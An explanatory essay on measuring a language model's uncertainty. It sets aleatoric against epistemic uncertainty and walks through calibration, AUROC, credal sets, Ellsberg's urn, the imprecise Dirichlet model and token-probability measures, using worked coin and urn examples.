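# Whether a Generative Model's Output Distribution Can Express What the Model Does Not Know

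## What the question is and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use language models to produce answers, drawing each piece of text from those probabilities. Engineers and researchers also use the probabilities as a sign of what the model does not know. The field that develops and tests such signs is called uncertainty quantification. It helps people decide which answers a person should check, and which questions a system should look up or decline. The question of whether a probability can express a lack of knowledge is older than language models, and it can be stated using two coins.

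Suppose a forecaster has to give the probability of heads for two coins. She knows the first is fair because she has tossed it many thousands of times. The second came from a joke shop and has either two heads or two tails, but she has not seen which. She says 50% for both. A better-informed forecaster would give the same number for the fair coin, but anyone who had seen both faces of the joke-shop coin would say 100% or 0%. Her answers do not show that she is missing a fact about the second coin but not the first.

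A language model may spread its probability over several answers because it has something to learn or because the question has several right answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical question for each case. The first asks which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks. The only right answer is insulin, so a model that spreads its probability over several hormones has something to learn. The second asks which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. Several answers are right, including metformin and the sulfonylureas, and some are likelier than others, so a model may have nothing to learn even if it spreads its probability over them.

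### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Every step therefore has its own distribution. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that this is why methods made for choosing among a fixed list of labels do not carry over directly.

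The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If "San" has probability 0.5 as the first token, and "Jose" has probability 0.4 after "San", then "San Jose" has probability 0.2. The probabilities of all possible answers to one prompt make up the model's sampling distribution.

Operators can reshape this distribution with a setting called temperature. The program divides every score by the temperature before converting it to a probability, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they have probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1.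 Temperature affects how often a model's samples agree without changing what the model has learned, so a finding that they agree or disagree means little unless the temperature is also reported.

Three signs of uncertainty come out of the process:

- Token probabilities are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer.
- Variation among samples is what appears when someone puts the same question ten times and compares the answers.
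- Verbalized confidence is a probability, an interval or a hedge ("80% sure", "probably") that the model writes out as text.

When a model writes "80%" beside an answer, that figure is also a string of tokens drawn from the model's distribution, and nothing in the mechanism forces it to match the probability of that answer.

The three signs can fail together. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares methods based on all three and includes questions that omit information needed to answer them. The models often assumed one reading of such a question, so their answers had high token probabilities and agreed across samples. Verbalized confidence did better, but only for some models.

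### Four measures

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads. For possible answers with probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Two equally likely answers have an entropy of 1 bit. If one answer has 90% and the other 10%, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and a single certain answer has an entropy of zero. The formula treats "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" as different answers when applied to strings, so researchers often group answers by meaning before computing the entropy, and call the result semantic entropy.

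A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns to claims match how often those claims are true. If it assigns a probability of 70% to each of ten claims and seven are true, it is calibrated on those ten.

Expected calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 48 right (80%), a gap of 0.10. It states 60% confidence on the other 40 and gets 24 right (60%), so there is no gap. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

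AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well an uncertainty score separates wrong answers from right ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers score 0.5 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten would leave it unchanged but could make the scores badly calibrated.

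Calibration is the property people most often ask of a probability, but a forecaster can be calibrated while knowing very little. If a bag holds 1,000 joke-shop coins, half with two heads and half with two tails, a forecaster who gives each coin a 50% chance of heads without looking at it will see 500 heads. She is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of zero. A colleague who looks at both sides of each coin and says 100% or 0% is also perfectly calibrated, but knows every outcome. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) states the general case: a forecaster who reports the overall base rate for every input is calibrated but misses exactly the information that the inputs carry about the outcomes. In this example, that is 1 bit per coin. AUROC reveals the problem here, because a constant score cannot rank the coins and gets 0.5. But the score would also be 0.5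 for a bag of fair coins, where no forecaster could do better.

### Two meanings of epistemic uncertainty

The two coins' kinds of uncertainty are usually called aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is variety in the answers themselves, which would remain even for someone who knew everything relevant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data or a better model could remove it. The fair coin has only aleatoric uncertainty and the joke-shop coin only epistemic, but most real cases mix them. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of a coin someone has just handed you. A thousand tosses would show how far it leans towards heads, but the next toss would still be random.

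Researchers quantify "missing knowledge" in two ways, which can give opposite results.

One way looks at the learner's own beliefs. The learner does not hold a single probability of heads but a second-order distribution, that is, a distribution over the values which that probability might have. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the standard arithmetic in order to criticise it. Write Y for the outcome and Θ for the unknown true probability. Then

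H(Y) = H(Y | Θ) + I(Y; Θ).

The left side is the entropy of the learner's overall forecast. H(Y | Θ) is the entropy that would remain, on average, if the learner knew the true probability Θ, and it counts as aleatoric. I(Y; Θ) is the mutual information between the outcome and the true probability, and it counts as epistemic. It is large when the learner gives substantial weight to values of Θ that lead to different predictions about Y.

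For both coins the overall forecast is 50%, so H(Y) is 1 bit. The forecaster is certain that the fair coin's true probability is one half. Telling her this would not change her forecast, so H(Y | Θ) is also 1 bit and the mutual information is 0 bits. For the joke-shop coin, she considers true probabilities of 0 and 1 equally likely. Telling her which is correct would remove all her uncertainty about the outcome, so H(Y | Θ) is 0 bits and the mutual information is 1 bit.

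The calculation needs the second-order distribution as an input. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) therefore sets epistemic uncertainty to zero for a learner that supplies only one precise distribution over outcomes. A language model's sampling distribution for a single prompt is one such distribution, so calculating the mutual information requires a second-order distribution from another source, such as several models.

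The other way of measuring ignores what the learner believes about its own forecast and compares the forecast with the truth. Tomov and colleagues take the reference distribution p*, the true distribution of answers to the question, and the model's distribution p, and use the identity

cross-entropy(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

H(p*), the entropy of the true answers, is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p* log₂(p*/p), which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the model gives too little probability to answers that occur. If the joke-shop coin has two heads, the divergence of the forecaster's 50% from the truth is 1 bit, compared with 0 bits for the fair coin.

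The definitions agree for the two coins as described, which may be why people switch between them without noticing. They differ once the forecaster is wrong about what sort of coin she has. She says 50% in every row of this table.

| What the forecaster believes | What the coin is | Mutual information | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly fair | Fair | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Certainly fair | Two heads | 0 bits | 1 bit |
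| Two heads or two tails, equally likely | Two heads | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two heads or two tails, equally likely | Fair | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The second row is the dangerous one for anyone relying on a model, because the learner's beliefs don't reflect the error at all. The last row is the coin version of an example by Tomov and colleagues, in which several models each put all their probability on a different answer. The true answers happen to be evenly spread, so the models' average is exactly right even though they disagree as much as possible.

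A learner's own beliefs are enough to compute mutual information. KL divergence also needs the reference distribution, which can almost never be recovered from real data because each case has only one recorded outcome. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating cases. They wrote the rules of three small worlds (peer review, credit risk and the hiding of secret information in file names), generated cases, and described each case in a memo that leaves out some of the facts that decide the outcome. The exact probability of the outcome given the memo can then be calculated from the rules. For one invented paper, the probability of acceptance is 0.860. This let them measure the KL divergence of 16 current models directly, after giving each model 25 example memos with their outcomes. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence in peer review, and Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the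 other two worlds. Outside such simulations, researchers have to estimate the reference distribution or use questions with a single right answer.

The two quantities fit into one formula. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) score a model's own predictions by how probable they are under the true distribution, and show that the expected score splits into a KL divergence, the mutual information and the average entropy of the model's predictions. This KL divergence runs in the opposite direction, from the model's distribution to the true one, and penalizes giving probability to impossible outcomes. For the two-headed coin it is infinite, because the forecaster gives tails a 50% chance. Alamri and colleagues interpret it as a measure of hallucination, and note that, unlike the other two terms, it generally cannot be computed without knowing the true distribution.

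### Whether the division holds up

Several researchers doubt that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" name two definite things, and their usual example is the joke-shop coin, whose probability of heads is believed to be either 0 or 1. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, observe that this belief has maximal epistemic uncertainty if we measure disagreement, but nearly minimal epistemic uncertainty if we count the possibilities that remain open, since only two are left. Others define epistemic uncertainty by distance from the training data, so for them the answer depends on what the data were. Wimmer and colleagues make the same point with a learner who considers every value of the true probability equally likely. That is a common way to represent complete ignorance, yet its mutual information is only 0.28 bits, with 0.72 bits counted as aleatoric. They conclude that mutual information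 measures conflict between possibilities more than it measures ignorance. This objection is sound, but it concerns which quantity should be called epistemic uncertainty, and nobody disputes the arithmetic. It is also one reason some theorists prefer to represent ignorance by a whole set of distributions, called a credal set.

Aleatoric uncertainty is also hard to define. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain however much data they collect. Kirchhof and colleagues report that one school calls this error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while another calls it epistemic because a better choice of model would. Chatbots make the distinction harder to draw. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, the spread of answers is irreducible given only that text, but the chatbot could reduce it by asking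 which country. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* makes the same case in much the same words, so the two should count as one source. Both also cite an experimental result that matters more to practitioners than the definitions do. Across twelve methods, estimates labelled aleatoric and estimates labelled epistemic had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so a product that reports the two separately may be reporting the same signal twice.

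Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the vocabulary is at fault because researchers use two words, "aleatoric" and "epistemic", for at least half a dozen quantities. They start instead from a decision and the loss that follows from getting it wrong, and define uncertainty as the loss a learner expects from its own best action. This uncertainty can be divided into a reducible and an irreducible part once someone has specified the loss, the learning method and the policy for acquiring new data. On this account, mutual information is only an estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove, and sometimes a poor one. They add that no measure of a model's own uncertainty is enough by itself to show whether to trust the model, and the second row of the table supports this.

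A claim that more data would reduce uncertainty needs to state where the data will come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that epistemic uncertainty cannot be both the mutual information and the part of uncertainty that vanishes with more training data, although both views are common. In the proof, a hidden fair bit fixes the label in one region, while all the training data come from a second region, where the labels are coin flips. The mutual information about the hidden bit stays at 1 bit however many examples the learner collects from the second region, but a single observation from the first region reduces it to zero. In the joke-shop coin example, that observation corresponds to looking at the coin's faces, and the training data correspond to ten thousand tosses of some other coin.

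Defenders of the division accept most of this. In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) point out that a fair coin toss becomes partly predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state, so uncertainty that was aleatoric becomes epistemic. They infer that the distinction is clear only within a stated model of analysis, and define epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty the available experiments could reduce. *JUCAL* (2026) similarly notes that measuring an additional input feature changes the problem and can remove some of the aleatoric uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves grant that the terms remain useful, provided that writers say exactly what they mean by them.

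That position seems right, and for a language model the statement can be short. It has to specify the prompt, which answers count as the same, and whether the model may ask a question back or look something up. If the model gets the Harry Potter question and cannot ask which release is meant, several release dates belong to the reference distribution, and a model that spreads its probability over them is not ignorant. If the prompt also includes "in the United Kingdom", the same spread means that the model does not know the date.

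## Choose how ignorance is to be represented

A single probability cannot show how the forecaster's 50% for the fair coin differs from her 50% for the joke-shop coin. To represent her beliefs more fully, philosophers and statisticians have proposed using either a second-order distribution or a credal set, which contains every probability distribution that her evidence leaves open. Anyone who measures a language model has to choose among these three representations, because the choice determines what would count as a sign of ignorance.

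A single probability does not show how much evidence supports it. John Maynard Keynes called that amount the weight of the argument in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921). New evidence may raise or lower the probability of a claim, but either way it adds weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) applies the idea to two coins. Someone has watched a hundred tosses of one coin, about half of them heads, and has never seen the other tossed. She may reasonably give both coins a 50% chance of heads, but only her estimate for the first has any weight.

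A second-order distribution can express the difference. The historical part of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* retells an example by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin (1982) about a bettor and three tennis matches. She knows that the players in match A are equally good. She has never heard of either player in match B. She has heard that one player in match C is much better, but not which one. She gives the player who serves first a 50% chance in every match. Gärdenfors and Sahlin then rate how reliable each possible probability is. The ratings form a narrow peak at 50% for match A, spread out for match B, and form a U for match C, high near 0% and 100%. Match A is like the fair coin, match C is like the joke-shop coin, and match B is like a coin that might lean either way by any amount.

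The difficulty is choosing the second-order distribution before any data arrive. A forecaster who knows nothing usually treats every value as equally likely, but Martin (2026), in *Statistics, imprecise probabilities, and possibilistic inferential models*, objects that a uniform distribution is not the same as ignorance. What counts as "equally likely" depends on how the forecaster lists the possibilities. If she is about to draw a marble from a closed bag, red gets 1/2 when she lists the colours as "red" and "other", but 1/4 when she lists them as "red", "blue", "green" and "other". *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) raises this problem and uses a set of starting distributions instead of one.

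The same problem arises with continuous quantities. Suppose a 60-mile drive takes between one and two hours. If all durations are equally likely, the chance that it takes more than an hour and a half is 1/2. But a drive that long has an average speed below 40 miles an hour, and if all average speeds between 30 and 60 are equally likely, the chance is 1/3. Sometimes there is no natural list of possibilities. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger pulling a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and asks how likely it is that the next object will be toothpaste.

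### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known argument for credal sets comes from an example Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and each of these tickets pays $1 if it wins.

| Ticket | Wins on | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Black | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
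| IV | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer ticket I to ticket II, and ticket IV to ticket III. No single probability distribution makes both choices maximize expected winnings. If r, b and y are the probabilities of red, black and yellow, preferring I to II requires r > b, while preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r.

A second-order distribution does not help if the chooser averages it before she bets. The urn may hold any number of black balls from 0 to 60. If she considers all 61 numbers equally likely, the average probability of black is 1/3, the same as for red, and she should be indifferent between the two tickets in each pair.

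A credal set keeps the possible distributions separate. Every distribution in it gives red a probability of 1/3, but the probability of black ranges from 0, its lower probability, to 2/3, its upper probability. A cautious chooser who judges each ticket by its lower probability of winning takes I (1/3) over II (0) and IV (2/3) over III (1/3). Isaac Levi developed this account of belief from 1974 onwards, most fully in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). He argued that a person may see clearly that her evidence does not support any one number. James Joyce (2005) argued similarly that the right response to unspecific evidence is a spread of probabilities.

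Not everyone draws this lesson from the urn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which the preferences were rarer than people usually suppose. It also reports Al-Najjar and Weinstein's (2009) explanation that people avoid the bet whose odds could have been rigged because, in real life, someone who offers a bet often has an advantage. Someone who had precise probabilities but suspected rigging would pick the same tickets. This makes the choices weaker evidence of what people believe, but the information given in the example still fixes the probability of red and leaves that of black open.

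We can also read lower and upper probabilities as prices. Consider a ticket that pays $1 if the ball is a given color. The color's lower probability is the most the chooser would pay for the ticket, and its upper probability is the least she would accept to sell it. For the red ticket, both prices are about 33 cents. She would pay nothing for the black ticket and would sell it only for 67 cents or more. At any price in between, she would neither buy nor sell it.

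Bruno de Finetti derived the rules of probability from betting, requiring everyone to name one price at which they would both buy and sell a bet. C. A. B. Smith dropped this requirement in 1961, and Peter Walley built a full theory of statistics without it in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). The formal part of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* gives the conditions that buying prices must meet. For example, the price of a bet should be at least the smallest amount it can return, and the price of two bets together should be at least the sum of their separate prices. Prices meet the conditions exactly when they are the lowest expected values that some credal set gives to the bets. This is the counterpart for intervals of de Finetti's result about single probabilities.

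An interval for each answer contains less information than a credal set. If someone knows only that black and yellow each have a probability between 0 and 2/3, "black or yellow" could have any probability from 0 to 1. In Ellsberg's credal set, that probability is always 2/3, because any distribution that gives more to black gives that much less to yellow.

### How an interval records the amount of evidence

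Evidence usually comes as counts, and for that case Walley (1996) proposed the imprecise Dirichlet model. It starts from an ordinary Bayesian method for learning a frequency. Before the real tosses, the learner acts as if she had already seen s imaginary ones, of which a share t were heads. After n real tosses with a heads, her probability of heads on the next toss is

(a + s·t) / (n + s).

A standard Bayesian chooses one value of t. Walley fixes s and lets t take every value between 0 and 1. The result is lowest when none of the imaginary tosses are heads and highest when all of them are. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, gives the bounds:

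lower probability = a / (n + s)

upper probability = (a + s) / (n + s).

With s = 2, three heads in four tosses give the interval from 3/6 to 5/6. The table compares these intervals with what a Bayesian gets by setting t to one half.

| Heads and tosses | Probability with s = 2, t = 1/2 | Interval with s = 2 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0.50 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 3 in 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.83 | 0.33 |
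| 30 in 40 | 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.76 | 0.05 |
| 100 in 200 | 0.50 | 0.495 to 0.505 | 0.01 |

The width is s/(n + s), so it depends on the number of tosses but not on their results. Bernard objects that the single starting distribution gives the same prediction for the next toss before any data as after 100 heads and 100 tails, as the first and last rows show.

Walley's example was a bag of marbles, and Lee reproduces the calculation in a software package. If one of six draws is red and s = 2, the probability of red on the next draw is between 0.125 and 0.375, however many other colours there are. A Bayesian who starts with one imaginary marble of each colour would instead put the probability at 0.25 if she lists two colours and 0.125 if she lists ten.

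Someone still has to choose s. If s is close to zero, one red marble makes red almost certain. As s grows without limit, the interval approaches 0 to 1 whatever the data are. According to *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014), statisticians often choose s so that the first observation halves the interval's width. For the next toss of a coin, s = 1 does this, whereas s = 2 leaves two thirds of the width.

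The best value of s also depends on the subject. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) studies cases where several components fail together from one cause. It finds that s = 2 makes the model learn too fast when a type of failure has not yet occurred. For example, with no failures in 40 trials, the formula gives an upper probability of 2/42, or under 5%, which may be far too confident for a safety system.

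Width also does not measure conflict in the evidence. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about whether a coin favours heads or tails, the learner has plenty of evidence but should still be unsure.

The counts must also be evidence about whatever is unknown. Suppose someone asks a language model the same question 40 times and it answers "Paris" 30 times. The interval from 0.71 to 0.76 then describes how likely the model is to answer "Paris" next time. Another 400 samples would narrow the interval without adding any evidence that Paris is the right answer.

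### Making decisions with a credal set

A single probability distribution gives every option one expected value, so the chooser can rank them all, whereas a credal set gives each option a range of expected values, and the ranges may overlap. Suppose someone may choose one of five options before a ball is drawn from Ellsberg's urn. As before, b is the probability of black and lies between 0 and 2/3.

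| Option | Expected value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black ticket: $12 if black | 12b | $0 | $8 |
| Yellow ticket: $12 if yellow | 8 − 12b | $0 | $8 |
| $3 for certain | 3 | $3 | $3 |
| Black ticket with a $1 fee | 12b − 1 | −$1 | $7 |
| $2 for certain | 2 | $2 | $2 |

Under interval dominance, the chooser rejects an option if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest. Here she rejects only the $2, because she could have $3 for certain. She keeps the black ticket with the fee, even though she could have the same ticket without the fee.

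Under maximality, she rejects an option if some other option is better according to every distribution in the set. This removes the ticket with the fee as well as the $2. The $3 remains, because the black ticket beats it only if b is above 1/4, and the yellow ticket only if b is below 5/12. Joyce (2010) pictured a credal set as a committee whose members each hold one precise distribution. In the version Carr (2019) describes, the committee decides by unanimous vote, which amounts to the same test.

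Under Levi's rule, E-admissibility, the chooser keeps only options that are best according to at least one distribution in the set. She now rejects the $3 too, because for every b, either the black or the yellow ticket has an expected value of at least $4, and she keeps both tickets.

Under maximin, she takes the option whose lowest expected value is highest, which is the $3. Levi's rule excludes the $3 because every member of the committee thinks one of the tickets is worth more, though they disagree about which. If she may toss a fair coin to choose between the tickets, her expected payoff is $4 whatever the urn holds, and all four rules then exclude the $3.

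The $3 represents a safe fallback, such as passing a question to a person instead of answering it. Different decision rules can lead to different choices about when to use the fallback, even with the same intervals. An engineer who gives a system intervals but no decision rule therefore hasn't specified when it should use the fallback.

### Three objections to credal sets

Elga argues that no decision rule for intervals is acceptable for a perfectly rational person. Suppose someone's probability of rain runs from 10% to 80%, and she cares only about money. She knows that she will be offered two bets, one straight after the other:

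- The bet against rain wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains.
- The bet on rain wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry.

If she takes both bets, she gains $5 whether or not it rains. Someone with a single probability of rain always takes at least one, because she takes the bet against rain if that probability is below 60% and the bet on rain if it is above 40%. For the person with the interval, the expected value ranges from −$5 to $12.50 for the bet against rain and from −$7.50 to $10 for the bet on rain. Maximality and E-admissibility let her refuse each bet when it is offered, so she may end up with nothing when she could have had a certain $5.

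Elga considers several repairs. The bettor could act as if her probability were 45%, the midpoint of the interval. She would then value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, but if the evidence is too vague to determine a probability, it is hard to see why it should determine an exact price. She could instead plan to accept the second bet if she refuses the first. But the second bet's possible payoffs are the same whether or not she refused an earlier one, so Elga sees no reason for someone who cares only about money to treat the two situations differently.

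The argument did not cover every rule. Sahlin and Weirich pointed out that maximin gives the right result if the person looks ahead, and Elga accepts the correction in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). The person can foresee that if she refuses the first bet, she will also refuse the second and gain nothing. If she takes the first, she will want the second as well, because it turns a possible loss into a certain $5, so she takes both. Elga adds that maximin has another serious drawback, which is that it can make a person pay to avoid relevant information. Chandler made the same point about foresight in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* (2014). In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele instead defend rules that merely permit refusing both bets.

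Elga's example is a real problem for someone who decides one bet at a time, but much less of one for an engineer who sets a system's policy in advance, because she chooses among whole plans. Taking both bets is worth $5 and refusing both is worth $0 under every distribution in the set, so even interval dominance rules out refusing both.

The second objection, from Roger White (2010), concerns dilation, in which learning something makes an interval wider. Suppose an observer knows nothing about whether one remote lake is deeper than another. A friend who knows takes a fair coin, writes the true answer ("deeper" or "not deeper") on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and paints over the original markings. She then tosses the coin, and it lands with "deeper" facing up.

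Before the toss, the observer's probability of heads was 1/2. Now that she sees "deeper", she knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true. If a member of her credal set gives the claim probability x, it gave probability x/2 to heads with "deeper" up, and x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2 to "deeper" coming up at all. Dividing the first by the second gives a new probability of heads of x, which can be anything from 0 to 1. If "not deeper" had come up, the new probability would have been 1 − x, which covers the same range. The observer can therefore predict before the toss that her interval will widen from exactly 1/2 to everything between 0 and 1, whichever side lands up.

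White argues that this breaks the Reflection Principle, which requires a person's present beliefs to match the beliefs she expects to have later. Topey concludes in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that defenders of Joyce's account must either find a compelling reason to reject the principle or accept a precise probability in White's case. The usual reply is that every member of the set obeys the principle, because the average of x and 1 − x is 1/2. The set spans the same interval after either result, but a member that moves to 0.9 after "deeper" would have moved to 0.1 after "not deeper".

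This answers the charge of inconsistency reasonably well, but dilation still causes problems. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information has positive expected value for someone with precise probabilities, and dilation undermines that result for credal sets. Dilation also shows that an interval's width does not reliably measure the amount of evidence, since the observer's interval grew when she learned something.

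The third objection is inertia, which means that someone who starts from an interval of 0 to 1 may never learn anything. Suppose a coin lands heads either three quarters of the time or one quarter of the time, and ten tosses all come up heads. This multiplies the odds that it favours heads by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. A member of the credal set that began at 1% rises to 99.8%, but a member that began at one in a billion reaches only 0.006%, and the set always contains others that began lower. The interval therefore remains 0 to 1 however many times the coin is tossed.

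Walley accepted this as a consequence of claiming to know nothing, and recommended starting from sets that represent less than total ignorance. If the interval starts at 1% to 99%, the same ten heads move it to between 99.8% and almost 100%. The imprecise Dirichlet model avoids inertia in a similar way. Its interval for the next toss starts at 0 to 1, but fixing s excludes starting distributions that the data would hardly change. Other theorists suggest removing distributions from the set if they predicted the data very badly. Each remedy needs a number that the evidence does not supply, such as s, the 1% or a cut-off for removal, so a credal set makes the starting point less arbitrary but still requires judgement.

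### The Bayesian reply from resilience

Defenders of precise probabilities answer Keynes without using an interval. They look at how far new evidence would move a probability. Brian Skyrms calls a probability resilient if it would move only a little. In the table, the person with the coin of unknown bias and the person who has seen 100 tosses both start by considering every bias equally likely.

| Coin | Heads on the first toss | Heads on the second toss, after one head | Two heads in a row |
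|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 50 heads seen in 100 tosses | 0.50 | 0.505 | 0.25 |
| Unknown bias | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Joke-shop coin | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

The first column does not distinguish the coins, but the others do. They come from the joint distribution, which gives the probabilities of several outcomes together. If the forecaster has something to learn about the coin, the result of one toss helps predict the next. In this respect the joint distribution is more informative than a plain interval, which could run from 0 to 1 for both the coin of unknown bias and the joke-shop coin.

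The same effect appears when someone averages two opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that fits two tosses of one coin. One expert gives each toss a 1/3 chance of heads, another gives each toss 2/3, and both consider the tosses independent. The average of their opinions gives each toss a 1/2 chance of heads, but it gives two heads a probability of 5/18 instead of the 1/4 expected from independent tosses. The encyclopedia presents this as a fault of averaging, since the average loses the independence that both experts agree on. The extra 1/36 is useful to someone looking for missing knowledge, since it arises only because the average leaves open which expert is right.

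Resilience does not explain why anyone should prefer to bet on the fair coin. For a single toss, both coins have a 50% chance of heads, so a person who maximises expected winnings will value the bets equally. The encyclopedia notes that she could give more weight to resilient probabilities when she bets, but this would depart from standard Bayesian theory as much as credal sets do.

Martin has a more general objection, based on a theorem that he proved with Balch and Ferson in 2019. For any method that turns data into a single probability distribution over an unknown quantity, there are false claims to which the method often gives a high probability. For example, if a coin is exactly fair, it is false that its probability of heads lies outside the range from 0.4999 to 0.5001. Yet a Bayesian who began with all values equally likely will give that claim a probability of at least 99.8% after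 100 tosses, however they fall. Martin concludes that reliable statistics requires imprecise probabilities. The theorem is correct, but its importance depends on which claims a user cares about, and few people would ask about a range that narrow. Martin's other example, the point where a fitted line crosses zero, is closer to ordinary statistical work.

The choice of representation therefore depends on its use. A credal set suits someone who needs guaranteed bounds, or who wants a system to treat thin evidence more cautiously than good evidence when the probabilities look the same. Like a second-order distribution, it has to come from something other than a single sampling distribution. A joint distribution may be enough to find out whether a forecaster has something to learn, and a language model defines one. A researcher can put one answer in the prompt and compare the model's probabilities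 for the next answer with those it gave before.

That comparison does not reveal misplaced certainty, however. If the forecaster is wrongly certain that the joke-shop coin is fair, her 50% is as resilient as that of someone who has tested a fair coin thousands of times.

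## Measure how much the model's answers vary

The simplest sign of a model's uncertainty is how widely its sampling distribution spreads. Nobody can list every possible answer, so engineers estimate the spread. They can multiply the token probabilities of an answer, or sample several answers and count how often each one appears. Both methods estimate the same distribution, so if "Paris" has a probability of 0.9, about nine in ten samples will be "Paris". Token probabilities can mislead because they depend on an answer's length and wording. Counts are also imperfect, since they vary by chance and someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing.

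### The probability of a whole answer

Programs add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, because the product of many probabilities becomes too small to store accurately. An extra token can never raise the total. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of two tokens has a probability of 0.81 and an answer of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.12, even if both make the same claim.

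The usual correction, length normalization, divides the sum by the number of tokens. Converting the result back into a probability gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both answers. Perplexity is one divided by this mean, or 1.11 here.

Averaging token probabilities can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a 20-token sentence gives the year of a treaty. The token for the year has a probability of 0.3, and the other 19 have 0.99 each. The product is 0.25, which is a reasonable warning, but the geometric mean is 0.93. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) notes that length normalization has had some success in experiments but has little theoretical justification. It in effect assumes that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. MARS and TokenSAR, two methods in the survey by Kang and colleagues, instead weight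 the tokens by raising each token's probability to a power that reflects how much the token contributes to the answer.

Differences in wording can also raise the entropy, even when the meaning is the same. Kuhn and colleagues imagine a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The most likely string has a probability of only 0.5, although the model names Paris 90% of the time. The entropy is 0.94 nats over the strings and 0.33 nats over the meanings. (A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Calculating the exact probability of a meaning would require adding up the probabilities of every way of expressing it.

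The same confusion arises with single tokens. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) finds that token entropy stays near zero through most of an answer and jumps at a few steps that shape the rest of it. A jump may mean that the model splits probability between different answers, or only between "St" and "Saint" as the start of the same name.

### Predicting text and judging truth

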